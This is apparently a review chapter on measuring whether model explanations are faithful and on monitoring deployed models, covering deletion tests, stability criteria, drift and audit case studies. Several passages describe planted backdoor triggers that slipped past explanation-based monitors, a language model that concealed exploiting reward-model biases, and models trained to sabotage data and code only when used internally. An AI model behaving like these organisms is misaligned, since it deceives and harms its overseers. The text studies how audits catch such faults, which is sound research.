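Faithfulness is hard to measure for an opaque model because there is usually no correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can get around this by building models with known faults or testing an explanation against the model's responses to new inputs.

Deletion tests remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred input, restore the highest-ranked parts first, and measure how quickly the score recovers. Shanklin and colleagues compare three related measures:

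- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the selected inputs, so a high value is good.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score after keeping only the selected inputs, so a low value is good.
- Infidelity treats the attributions as predictions of how much the score will change when inputs change, and averages the squared errors, so a low value is good.

They construct a model with four inputs whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the results for three explanations, with the best value in each column in bold.

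| Attributions to the four inputs | Two highest-ranked inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the most faithful by one measure. The one in the top row predicts every single change exactly, but inputs 1 and 2 alone are far from sufficient, giving a score of only 1. The explanation that highlights inputs 3 and 4 does badly on infidelity because it gives input 1 an attribution of 2 instead of 12, yet removing inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19.

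All three measures work, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that each tests a different claim. A list of important inputs can mean, for instance, that the output depends on those inputs or that they are enough to produce it. People therefore have to decide which claim matters for a given use. For a refused applicant, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparisons with someone close to the standard for approval, because she wants to know why she fell short of it. Matching the measure to the use seems right, but it also lets lenders choose whichever measure makes their explanations look best, so a lender should commit to one before seeing the results.

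Some popular measures of explanation quality fail even when the right answer is known. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations in the form of curves and checked whether six measures rated the intact versions better. Three did so at least 95 percent of the time on average. Infidelity worked when the damage was added noise, but when the curve's values were shuffled, it rated the intact version better only 35 percent of the time. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated an explanation is, rated the damaged version better about two times in three. Because the test used curves, it may favour measures that work well with curves, including the researchers' own. But the result casts doubt on any quality score that rewards concentration, including the one in Pathak's *TRACE*, which measures how much of a prediction the leading inputs account for.

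The researchers' own measure rebuilds the model's predictions from an explanation and checks them on new data. On 13 real datasets, SHAP reproduced 80 percent of the variation in the models' output. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, reproduced 54 percent, or 76 percent after the researchers rescaled its contributions.

Yet this measure could not distinguish the income model from the postcode model. An attribution based on the data distribution assigns half the score to each input. The two inputs are equal in the records, so the halves add up to exactly the right output for either model, and the explanation would get a perfect mark. But for someone with an income score of 0.7 and a postcode score of 0.5, it would predict 0.6, when model A gives 0.7 and model B gives 0.5. A faithfulness measure that uses only recorded cases is itself behavioural evidence. A deletion test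 does better because it creates new cases. For model A, replacing the applicant's income score with the average changes her result from 0.5 to 0.6, and replacing her postcode score has no effect.

### Stability and agreement

Another approach checks whether explanations are consistent. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) repeats explanations of the same case and tests whether the differences between inputs' importance scores exceed the random variation between runs. SHAP gave almost identical results every time on two of four datasets. On the two more complex datasets, the scores of the less important inputs showed signs of overlap, so the lower part of a ranking may be partly due to chance.

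Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn consistency into two criteria. Explanation method robustness applies to one method, which should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are two cases with their outputs, $X$ is the explanation, and $d'$ and $d$ are distances between cases and between explanations, then

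$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i),X(z_j))<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i),X(z_j))>\delta'$$

People set the four tolerances to suit the context. Different cases need to receive different explanations only with high probability, since two unlike applicants can be refused for the same reason. Explanatory robustness means that several methods with the same goal should agree about the same case but not across different cases.

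The requirement of difference is a useful addition to stability, because a method that always returned the same explanation would be perfectly stable. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which most saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, looked very similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights. In another study, adding a constant to every input changed the maps but not the predictions.

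Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary for trust and accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. But even when treated only as necessary conditions, the criteria can count against a faithful explanation. Both also have versions that compare whole models, and the paper suggests measuring the distance between two models mainly by comparing their outputs. On the lender's records, the income and postcode models have identical outputs, so the distance is zero and the criterion requires them to have similar explanations. The interventional attribution would fail because it correctly gives them different explanations, while the attribution that credits both inputs equally would pass. Schuster and Boge allow for distances that also take a model's architecture into account, and an auditor would need one in a case like this.

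### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones, because explanations of opaque models are so hard to check. One of her examples is a pair of nearly identical saliency maps for two completely different predictions about the same image. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would amount to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person it is wrong about has no way of knowing. Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate, particularly for data with meaningful fields.

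Selbæk and Hammer measured how much less accurate simpler models are than opaque ones. They used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917 across eight classification datasets and four kinds of model. An additive model with a smooth curve for each input scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. Out of 1,000 pairs of positive and negative cases, the opaque models would rank about 17 more correctly than the additive model.

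They also rebuilt a predictor from the SHAP explanations of the opaque models, and it scored 0.895. They conclude that an organisation can keep the more accurate model, explain it with SHAP, and lose little of what an interpretable model would have revealed. They think the evidence leans against Rudin but does not settle the debate.

The comparison seems to favor opaque models explained with SHAP less than has been suggested. The SHAP figure is an average over many cases, but an applicant needs the explanation of her own refusal to be right. The SHAP curves left about 20 percent of the variation in the opaque models' output unexplained, whereas the additive model's curves explain all of its output because they are the model. The comparison also covers only one kind of interpretable model, and an interpretable model that includes a few interactions might close part of the gap.

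Other features of the study could make the true loss in performance larger. The study averaged four opaque models, but an organisation would choose its best one. The datasets cover subjects such as wine quality, spam and heart disease, and the researchers left out the credit dataset because too many of its fields had only two values. The average loss could also hide large differences between tasks.

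A lender can fit an additive model to its own records, compare it with the opaque one, and work out what the difference is worth in loans, rather than rely on an average from other fields. If the gap is as small as 0.017, the lender would need a good reason to prefer a model whose refusals it cannot reliably explain. A hospital that reads X-rays has less choice, because an additive model with a curve for every pixel would be useless. It would need another kind of interpretable model, or methods for examining the inside of the network.

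## Tests on models with known faults

An explanation can score well on faithfulness and still not help anyone find a fault. Researchers can test this directly by checking which metrics change in models with known faults.

### A planted cue in a text classifier

Shakhovska and colleagues built classifiers that read a message from a Telegram channel and predict whether people will forward it a lot or hardly at all. Some had a planted fault, so that adding a certain rare phrase to an unpopular message usually made the classifier rate it as popular. In the table, attack success is the share of unpopular messages that a classifier rated as popular once they contained the phrase.

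Accuracy and conformal coverage were calculated from the classifiers' predictions. Explanation drift was calculated from their weights as the cosine distance from a clean reference model, so 0 means the relative weights did not change.

| Attack strength | Attack success | Validation accuracy | Conformal coverage | Explanation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 73.3% | 0.899 | 0.098 |
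| 0.15 | 66.1% | 75.2% | 0.894 | 0.105 |
| 0.35 | 76.8% | 78.5% | 0.896 | 0.120 |
| 0.60 | 84.1% | 82.3% | 0.893 | 0.150 |
| 0.80 | 88.4% | 89.3% | 0.899 | 0.177 |

The sound classifier's 28 percent is close to its ordinary error rate of 27 percent. At the highest attack strength, the classifier misread 88 percent of the messages, but coverage was unchanged and accuracy was 16 points higher. Accuracy rose because the phrase also appeared in the validation messages, where it made popularity easier to predict. When the researchers checked the classifiers on clean messages instead, coverage stayed at about 0.90 while attack success rose from 24 to 89 percent.

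Explanation drift nearly doubled, but not enough to raise an alarm. The paper's certificate requires coverage of at least 0.88 and explanation drift of at most 0.20. All five classifiers in the table meet both conditions, so even the one whose output the attacker could almost always control would have qualified for the certificate.

A lower limit would have caught the strongest attack, but weaker ones would have been harder to detect. At a strength of 0.15, the attack already succeeded 66 percent of the time, while explanation drift had risen only from 0.098 to 0.105. In another of the paper's experiments, unpoisoned classifiers had a drift of 0.128 when trained on 4,000 messages and 0.18 when trained on 2,400. The comparison is rough because the set-ups may differ, but a limit strict enough to catch the weak attack would probably reject many sound classifiers.

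Validation accuracy tracked the attack as closely as explanation drift, which the paper calls "the only measured quantity that tracks the capture". The paper bases this claim on drift's correlation of 0.79 with attack success, but the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.80 for accuracy. Accuracy rose with attack success, which most people would take as good news. An engineer who treated an unexplained jump in accuracy as a warning could have caught this attack with an ordinary metric.

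A list of the text fragments whose importance had grown most would have been more useful than either score. Half of the top twenty fragments came from the planted phrase, so an analyst who read the list would have had a good chance of noticing it. But she could have produced the list only if her organisation had kept a trusted earlier model for comparison.

### The same kind of fault in a language model

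Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that they adapted to the same task. Attack success rose from 39 to 99 and then 100 percent as the attack got stronger. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

This time the explanations missed the fault too. In the earlier classifier, the researchers could read the weight on every text fragment, even if no message contained it. For the language model they used Integrated Gradients, which has to run on particular inputs. They ran it only on clean messages, which didn't contain the trigger phrase, so the phrase received almost no attribution. An auditor who computes gradients only on recorded loan applications can miss a dormant field for a similar reason.

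Explanation drift was also a poor alarm for this model in general, because even without an attack it stayed at or above the limit of 0.20 for every amount of training data and varied widely between runs. The researchers ran the attack only once at each strength and didn't test explanations on messages containing the phrase. Such a test might have revealed the fault, but an auditor would first have to suspect the phrase or find it by chance.

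### Drift, scarce data and pruning

Planted faults are rarer than ordinary problems such as old or insufficient training data. Shakhovska and colleagues trained Telegram classifiers on different numbers of messages from January and tested them on later months. The table shows four of the results.

| Test month | Training messages | Coverage | Explanation drift | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
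| January | 4,000 | 0.953 | 0.128 | 0.867 | 1.7% |
| January | 300 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.724 | 1.3% |
| May | 4,000 | 0.810 | 0.128 | 0.663 | 10.3% |
| May | 300 | 0.843 | 0.330 | 0.610 | 2.9% |

Under the certificate's limits, the classifier with little training data fails in January on explanation drift alone, and the one with plenty fails in May on coverage alone. The researchers conclude that neither kind of evidence can replace the other. They found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate, where coverage fell from 0.94 in 2019 to 0.85 in 2023.

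The independence of the two measures is less impressive than it looks, because explanation drift could not have responded to drift in the messages. The researchers calculated explanation drift from the trained classifier, which does not change when the messages do, so its value is the same in January and May. Accuracy fell in both situations, by 14 points with scarce data and by 20 points between January and May, so someone who tracked accuracy would have noticed both.

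Unlike accuracy and coverage, explanation drift doesn't require true outcomes. This is an advantage, although an organisation usually doesn't need to calculate anything to find out that its model had only 300 training examples. The alarm also depended on the type of model. When the researchers tried five types with 300 messages each, explanation drift exceeded 0.20 in three.

The coverage alarm also gives less warning than the paper suggests. The paper places the alarm in February, when a classifier trained on 2,400 messages had coverage of 0.89, below the target of 0.90 but above the certificate's limit of 0.88. Under that limit, the alarm would have come in March, when coverage was 0.872 and the share of confident errors had already risen from 2.3 to 4.8 percent.

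In a further test, the researchers pruned a classifier by setting the smallest 70 percent of its weights to zero, which people do to run a model on weaker hardware. Explanation drift rose to 0.26, while coverage on the March messages was 0.88, just within the limit. Coverage failed only after they had removed 85 percent of the weights. The paper presents this as another case in which explanations give the earlier warning. But in the main experiment, the unpruned classifier's coverage on the March messages was 0.872, already below the limit. The explanation alarm also means only that the old explanation no longer fits the pruned model, which may still predict as well as before.

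A monitoring metric sometimes finds the fault. One of the paper's systems predicted the popularity of Reddit posts by combining two classifiers, one for the text and one for data about the author and community. When the researchers corrupted the text, the system's error rate was 45 percent. Giving more weight to the more confident classifier did not lower it, because the text classifier stayed confident. Giving less weight to inputs that had drifted cut the error rate to 31 percent, though with intact inputs it raised the rate from 23 to 25 percent. It also made no difference for a Kyiv news channel when the text failed, because the other source was too weak to compensate.

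The paper also estimates how much explanation evidence adds when people already have prediction evidence. On Telegram, prediction evidence accounted for 74.8 percent of the variation in the error rate, and adding explanation evidence raised this to 75.5 percent. On Reddit, the figure rose from 57 to 67 percent. An extra variable almost always raises this figure a little, which may be all the Telegram gain reflects, but the Reddit gain looks more substantial.

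### Explanations when the data change

Finding out whether explanations stay faithful as data drift requires a separate test on the new data. Ozechi (2026) ran such a test in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using a public dataset of card transactions. The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random many times and flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60 percent of transactions and divided the others into four periods of 59,054 transactions each.

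Between 54 and 70 percent of the inputs had shifted significantly in each period. Two statistical tests showed no sign that the relationship between the inputs and fraud had changed. Such a change would have been another possible reason for the results.

Ozechi measured faithfulness by replacing the explanation's five highest-ranked inputs with typical values and recording the relative change in the model's score. The average change fell from 3.5 percent in the first period to 3.2 percent in the fourth, a relative drop of about 9 percent. The explanations were still much better than chance. Replacing only the highest-ranked input changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one.

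The explanations may not have become less accurate, because part of the 9 percent fall could have come from a change in the model's decisions that they correctly reflected. Over the same four periods, the model's decisions depended on a wider range of inputs, and the share of total importance the explanations assigned to the top five inputs fell from 0.18 to 0.17. If a decision depends a little on each of two hundred inputs, replacing five of them won't change it much, even if the explanation describes it perfectly.

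The study also does not show explanations failing while performance stays good. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, much more than faithfulness did. Ozechi acknowledges that the two fell together but still concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of faithfulness. That may be true in general, but in this experiment anyone monitoring F1 would have had reason to investigate.

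The clearest result comes from Ozechi, who used the original model's explanations to choose which inputs to replace in models retrained on newer data. Replacing those inputs changed the new models' scores only 72 to 77 percent as much as replacing inputs chosen using fresh explanations, but about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing inputs chosen at random. The gap between old and fresh explanations was present in the first period and did not grow. This suggests that a lender can use explanations from before an update as a rough guide to the new model, but shouldn't put them in refusal letters. The evidence comes from one dataset, one kind of model and one explanation method.

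### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Retraining can change a model's behaviour even when the data stay the same. The models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) are now old, but the experiments still show this unusually clearly. The researchers trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then compared the copies on ordinary test data and on stress tests, which use deliberately different inputs.

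Researchers trained one image classifier 50 times. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the copies seemed interchangeable. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy was 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so copies one standard deviation below and above that average would score about 17 and 22 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of which copies would do better on pixelated ones.

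The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that neither had encountered. A hospital using the original four types would have had little basis for choosing between these two models by their calibration, and would have discovered the difference only after buying a new type of camera.

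The study found similar differences among 100 versions of the language model BERT. It tested how accurately each version judged the similarity of two sentences and how strongly it associated occupations with men or women. Accuracy, measured as correlation with human judgements, ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual proportion of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ranking the versions by accuracy would have revealed almost nothing about which ones relied on gender.

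The researchers found all of these differences by choosing inputs that the ordinary tests left out, without using an explanation method. In the gender test, they changed "man" to "woman" in otherwise identical sentences and compared the outputs, much as the lender's analyst changes only the debt figure.

### Finding a cue that nobody has described

Explanation methods would be especially valuable if they revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether they do in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. Some models relied on an irrelevant cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

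The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this switched more than 85 percent of the images to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10 percent for every cue. They then compared the models' saliency maps, or heatmaps, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

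When faulty bone-age models received images with the tag, their heatmaps matched the tag's location with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. Heatmaps for sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model was using it. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur.

Engineers who don't know about a cue may look only at images without it. On such images, the heatmaps of faulty and sound bone-age models had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when the cue is unknown, but 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity on their scale, so the three methods did produce different heatmaps for the two kinds of model. The difference would not help an engineer much, because she has no sound copy of the model to compare with and the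 heatmaps do not show what is wrong.

Concept tests revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and they raised fewer false alarms. But they missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it, and tests for other concepts did not indicate that an unknown cue was present.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some participants, but not others, what cues to look for. The table gives the median ratings.

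| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had concept tests and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept tests lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. Adebayo and colleagues perhaps give this effect too little credit. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and an organisation whose reviewers were undecided might well have used the model anyway.

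Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often present in the explanations but people can't see it. They also argued that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a second model. For each type of cue, they trained 100 sound and 100 faulty networks to recognise simple shapes. They then used explanations of 70 networks of each kind to train the second model to distinguish sound networks from faulty ones. They tested it on the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

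| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

The heatmaps carried information even when an image didn't contain the cue. When the cue was absent from images of its associated shape, the second model was right 84 to 90 percent of the time. Explanations on clean inputs can therefore expose some faults, although they didn't reveal the trigger phrase in the language model. A plausible reason for the difference is that the cues in the shape experiments were common enough in one class to change how the networks processed that whole class, whereas the trigger phrase was rare.

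However, the second model had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, so the cue was not really unknown to it. An organisation looking for an undiscovered fault has no such collection. The results of Cardozo and colleagues still show that heatmaps contain more information than people get from them, so better tools for reading explanations might help.

Some later methods try to make the patterns easier to spot. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes software that groups similar heatmaps and passes the groups to an expert. A radiologist could easily dismiss one X-ray with a highlighted corner but would probably question three hundred of them. The survey still describes finding shortcuts with standard explanation toolkits as challenging, especially when the shortcuts are complex.

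### Auditing models for hidden objectives

The problem is harder with language models, because the fault may be a general aim that affects many kinds of answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had four human teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. During training, language models often receive scores from a reward model, a second model that estimates which answers people would prefer. The model under investigation exploited systematic biases in reward models and concealed that it did so.

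Such an exercise can measure how much structural access helps, but only if the teams that can examine the model's weights and the teams that can only talk to it differ in nothing else. Access to training data is a particular problem, since a team may find traces of the objective by searching the documents without examining the network. If a team with both weights and training data beats a team with neither, the result does not show whether the weights or the data made the difference. A proper comparison would also include teams with only the weights and teams with only the data. It would need several teams of each kind, because one team may be more skilled than another.

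Other researchers can now run such comparisons because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and datasets with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. An organiser can therefore decide what each team receives.

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* sets up a more controlled game with image classifiers. One team trains two similar models that perform nearly identically on harmless data, but one has a hidden harmful behaviour. The other team has to identify the compromised model with little or no information about the behaviour. It can compare the two networks directly, apply Integrated Gradients, or test how they respond to noise and adversarial inputs. This task is easier than most real audits, in which the auditor has only the suspect model and may not know whether it is faulty.

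In 2026, Anthropic tested its auditing process with blind audits of three models that it had trained to sabotage the company. The sabotage included deleting data, making harmful changes to code and giving unhelpful answers. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them internally but generally not in other use, so a record of ordinary conversations could look normal. Anthropic calls these models "overt" saboteurs because it did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade an audit. Catching them is therefore a minimum requirement for an auditing process, and success would not show that the process could catch a model that tries to hide.

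## Evidence from deployed systems

A researcher who plants a fault knows what an auditor should find, but someone investigating a deployed system usually starts with one puzzling decision and works backwards from whatever the organisation happened to record. Two practitioners published accounts of such cases in 2026 without naming the systems, so readers can assess their reasoning but can't verify the facts.

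### The fraud model's audit

The fraud-detection network that Pathak describes raised no alerts, yet its operators could not give auditors an adequate reason for one refusal. Pathak blames a slow decline in the quality of explanations. The share of sampled decisions without an adequate explanation, which Pathak calls explainability debt, rose from 11 percent in the first week to 17 percent in week 26 and 23 percent on the day of the audit. Pathak attributes two-thirds of the rise to a change in how many transactions customers made per day.

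The paper's details conflict. Pathak writes that nobody was measuring explanation quality, but the results include measurements from launch onwards and a remedy that staff applied in week 42. If Pathak reconstructed the measurements after the audit, the claim that the failure was predictable six months ahead benefits from hindsight. The forecast doesn't fit the measurements either. Its slope of 0.8 percentage points a week would have added about 41 points over the year, but the recorded rise was 12.

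Even the accuracy figure of 98.46 percent is odd. The training data contained 49 legitimate transactions for each fraudulent one. At that ratio, a model that approved everything would be 98 percent accurate, and the precision and recall that Pathak reports would give an accuracy of about 99.9 percent. Either the test data contained far more fraud than the training data, or one of the figures is wrong.

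Explainability debt, the new metric, was also within its limit of 25 percent on the day when nobody could answer the auditors, which is the most awkward detail for the proposal. But a separate check on transactions above $10,000 had been failing since at least week 39, so the full set of metrics would have given a warning.

The audit is still plausible, because a team can easily install explanation tools without checking whether their output would satisfy an auditor. But the only source for the story is Pathak, who has applied for a patent on the framework, and the 23 percent figure does not indicate how common the problem is.

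### Scoring explanations

Pathak distinguishes generating explanations from governing them, which means checking over time whether an organisation can still explain its decisions well enough. The distinction is useful because a lender that tested its explanation tool only at launch might not notice that the tool had become less reliable for new kinds of applicants.

Each week, the method scores the explanations for 500 decisions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading inputs' share of the prediction counts for 50 percent of the score, agreement between the two tools for 30 percent, and stability over time for 20 percent. The passing score is 0.75, or 0.90 for transactions above $10,000.

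Suppose both of the lender's tools wrongly blame a refusal on the applicant's postcode. The leading inputs account for 90 percent of the prediction, the tools' agreement is 0.8 and stability is 0.95. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.88, which passes. A correct explanation of a refusal that depended on dozens of inputs might get 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 on the same components, for a total of 0.65, which would count as debt.

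The score therefore doesn't explain a refusal, and it is weak evidence that the attached explanation is true. It could help staff decide which cases to examine by hand, as Pathak proposes. Breaking the results down by type of decision also helps, since 62 percent of explanations for large transactions failed.

The overall figure is harder to interpret because 40 percent of each sample comes from large transactions, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Pathak says that large transactions were 12 percent of the volume but contributed 18 of the 23 points, which would be impossible if the 23 percent referred to all decisions. Pathak also leaves open whether an organisation could improve its score without improving its explanations, which matters a great deal if regulators start to rely on the score.

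### Failures behind healthy dashboards

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a real error of the kind that Pathak's score could miss. The paper lists seven types of failure in systems that process about a billion events a day. One system, which scored risk under US banking guidance on models, correctly flagged high-risk cases, but the attribution tool listed geography as the reason when the model was responding to behaviour. Engineers then investigated the wrong input, and the false reason went into the audit documents. Staff discovered the mistake when they changed the geography value and the prediction barely changed.

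Pandey turns this into a routine check. The software replaces each of the highest-ranked inputs in an explanation with a neutral value, measures how much the output changes, ranks the inputs by the size of that change, and compares this ranking with the explanation's. In an artificial risk model, replacing the transaction rate changed the output by 0.451, while replacing geography changed it by 0.036. The correct explanation scored 0.907 for consistency and one that put geography first scored 0.357, but accuracy was the same because both explanations were of the same model.

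Pandey deliberately put geography first, so the experiment doesn't show how often attribution tools make this mistake. The check can also mislead when inputs interact. But unlike agreement between two tools, it tests the explanation against the model. Each test produces a small piece of structural evidence, in this case that changing geography made almost no difference to the decision.

In another case, a system had 100 to 150 milliseconds to retrieve data, add further details, score the case and apply some rules. When heavy traffic coincided with slow data services, a timeout switched the system to a simpler model with incomplete inputs. The switch kept response times within their target, but some decisions got worse. Staff found the problem by comparing latency spikes with acceptance and override rates.

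If a lender's system had switched to its simpler model for one applicant, an analyst who later reran the application on the full model would be explaining the output of a model that had not made the decision. To avoid this error, the analyst would need a runtime record of which model and data the system had used.

In a third system, the first step confused a client with someone whose details were nearly identical. Later steps fetched that person's profile and correctly applied the risk rules to it. Each step passed its own checks, and staff took several days to notice the problem. A faithful explanation of the risk score would have listed the other person's characteristics. The client might have spotted the error at once if she had seen them, but a monitoring figure for the risk model would not have helped her.

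Pandey gives only a few rough figures for the production cases, such as the latency budget, and the experiments use artificial data. In the experiment on narrowing recommendations, Pandey held accuracy almost constant by design, so the lack of an accuracy alarm isn't a finding. The catalogue also only partly supports the case against metrics, because staff found most of the seven failures by looking at other metrics, such as overrides or the variety of recommendations. One exception was the geography error, which they could find only by changing an input and rerunning the model.

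### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

Many of the most useful metrics depend on outcomes that are not yet known. Card fraud may be discovered days or weeks after a payment, and a clinical prediction may take years to confirm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) groups the substitutes used in the meantime into seven types. The table applies them to the lender.

| Proxy | What the lender monitors | Main blind spot |
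|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Changes in the overall pattern of estimates | The same estimate can come to mean a different risk |
| Input drift | Changes in applicants' details | Some changes are harmless, and risk can change without them |
| Uncertainty | Changes in the model's confidence | The model can be confident and wrong |
| Model disagreement | Differences between several models' estimates | Models with similar training can be wrong together |
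| Operational signs | Overrides, complaints and manual reviews | They appear late and also reflect policy or staffing |
| Early outcomes | The first missed payments | Early defaults may differ from later ones |
| Substitute outcomes | Warnings from rules or outside data | The warnings may be wrong and need checking against real outcomes |

Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online transactions from a public dataset. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then used it to score five later periods with different simulated changes. The proxies counted as reacting if their combined score fell clearly below its value without a simulated change. The F1 scores below use the outcomes that the proxies did not have.

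| Simulated change | F1, first period | F1, last period | Periods in which proxies reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.142 | Not applicable |
| Inputs only | 0.179 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 0.171 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Outcomes only | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In the first period, the three proxies changed when the inputs were altered, even though the model was performing no worse. When only the outcomes changed, the model's performance collapsed almost completely, but the proxies could not register this because they use only the inputs and the model's outputs, neither of which had changed.

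Solozobov simulated the change in outcomes by relabelling fraudulent transactions as legitimate, which reduced the fraud rate to 0.2 percent. Real fraudsters who learn to imitate honest customers would raise the fraud rate instead, but the proxies would also fail to detect that change. Model disagreement or early outcomes might reveal some of these changes, but Solozobov has not yet tested either.

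Solozobov also combines the available evidence into a score for whether it is sufficient. In a simulation without drift, the score fell below its minimum after about 32 days, mainly because the last confirmed outcomes were getting old. That period depends on a decay rate that Solozobov chose, so other organisations should not adopt it as a deadline. The score measures how much an organisation knows about its model's performance, but it cannot explain a decision.

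Structural methods alone do not solve this problem. Suppose a recession makes restaurant workers much more likely to default. The lender's applicants and estimates could look the same, and so would a faithful explanation of the model, because the model has not changed. But if the explanation showed that the model lowers its risk estimate for restaurant workers, a loan officer who follows the news could object before anyone missed a payment. She would be combining the explanation with knowledge that neither the model nor the dashboard contained.

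Organisations should also obtain some true outcomes early where possible, and Solozobov recommends doing so at regular intervals. A fraud team can do this by telephoning a random sample of customers, but a lender has no comparable way to find out early whether a five-year loan will be repaid.

### The health-cost algorithm

Outcome data that arrives promptly is useful only if it measures the right outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted health costs as a substitute for health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients.

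Suppose two patients are each predicted to cost $8,000, and each does. Both predictions are perfect, but one patient may be much sicker and have received less treatment. Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed this difference. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the classifiers predicted costs equally well for both racial groups, so even a breakdown of performance by race could have looked reassuring.

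*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing scores with evidence of illness and asking what the algorithm was supposed to predict, without needing an account of its internal workings. This is strong evidence against the view that only internals can reveal serious faults. It does not conflict with the separation theorem, which concerns faults that leave no trace in the records. This fault left a trace in health data that ordinary checks against cost would not have used.

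An explanation might have led someone to the same question. A doctor who learned that a very ill patient scored low because her past treatment had been cheap might have objected. But a faithful explanation would have described a model doing what its developers had trained it to do, and the doctor would still have needed to know why some patients' treatment costs less.

The audit established that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients as a group, but it was less suited to explaining why a particular patient was excluded. To find out whether that patient would have received extra help under a different rule, someone would have to score her again using a measure of illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a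 corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

### Records that contain stated reasons

Some runtime records contain what look like explanations. Language-model agents, which use software to carry out long tasks, often write out their reasoning before they act, and they may send messages to other agents. An investigator can search these records for an agent's apparent reasons for acting, which latencies and error rates cannot show.

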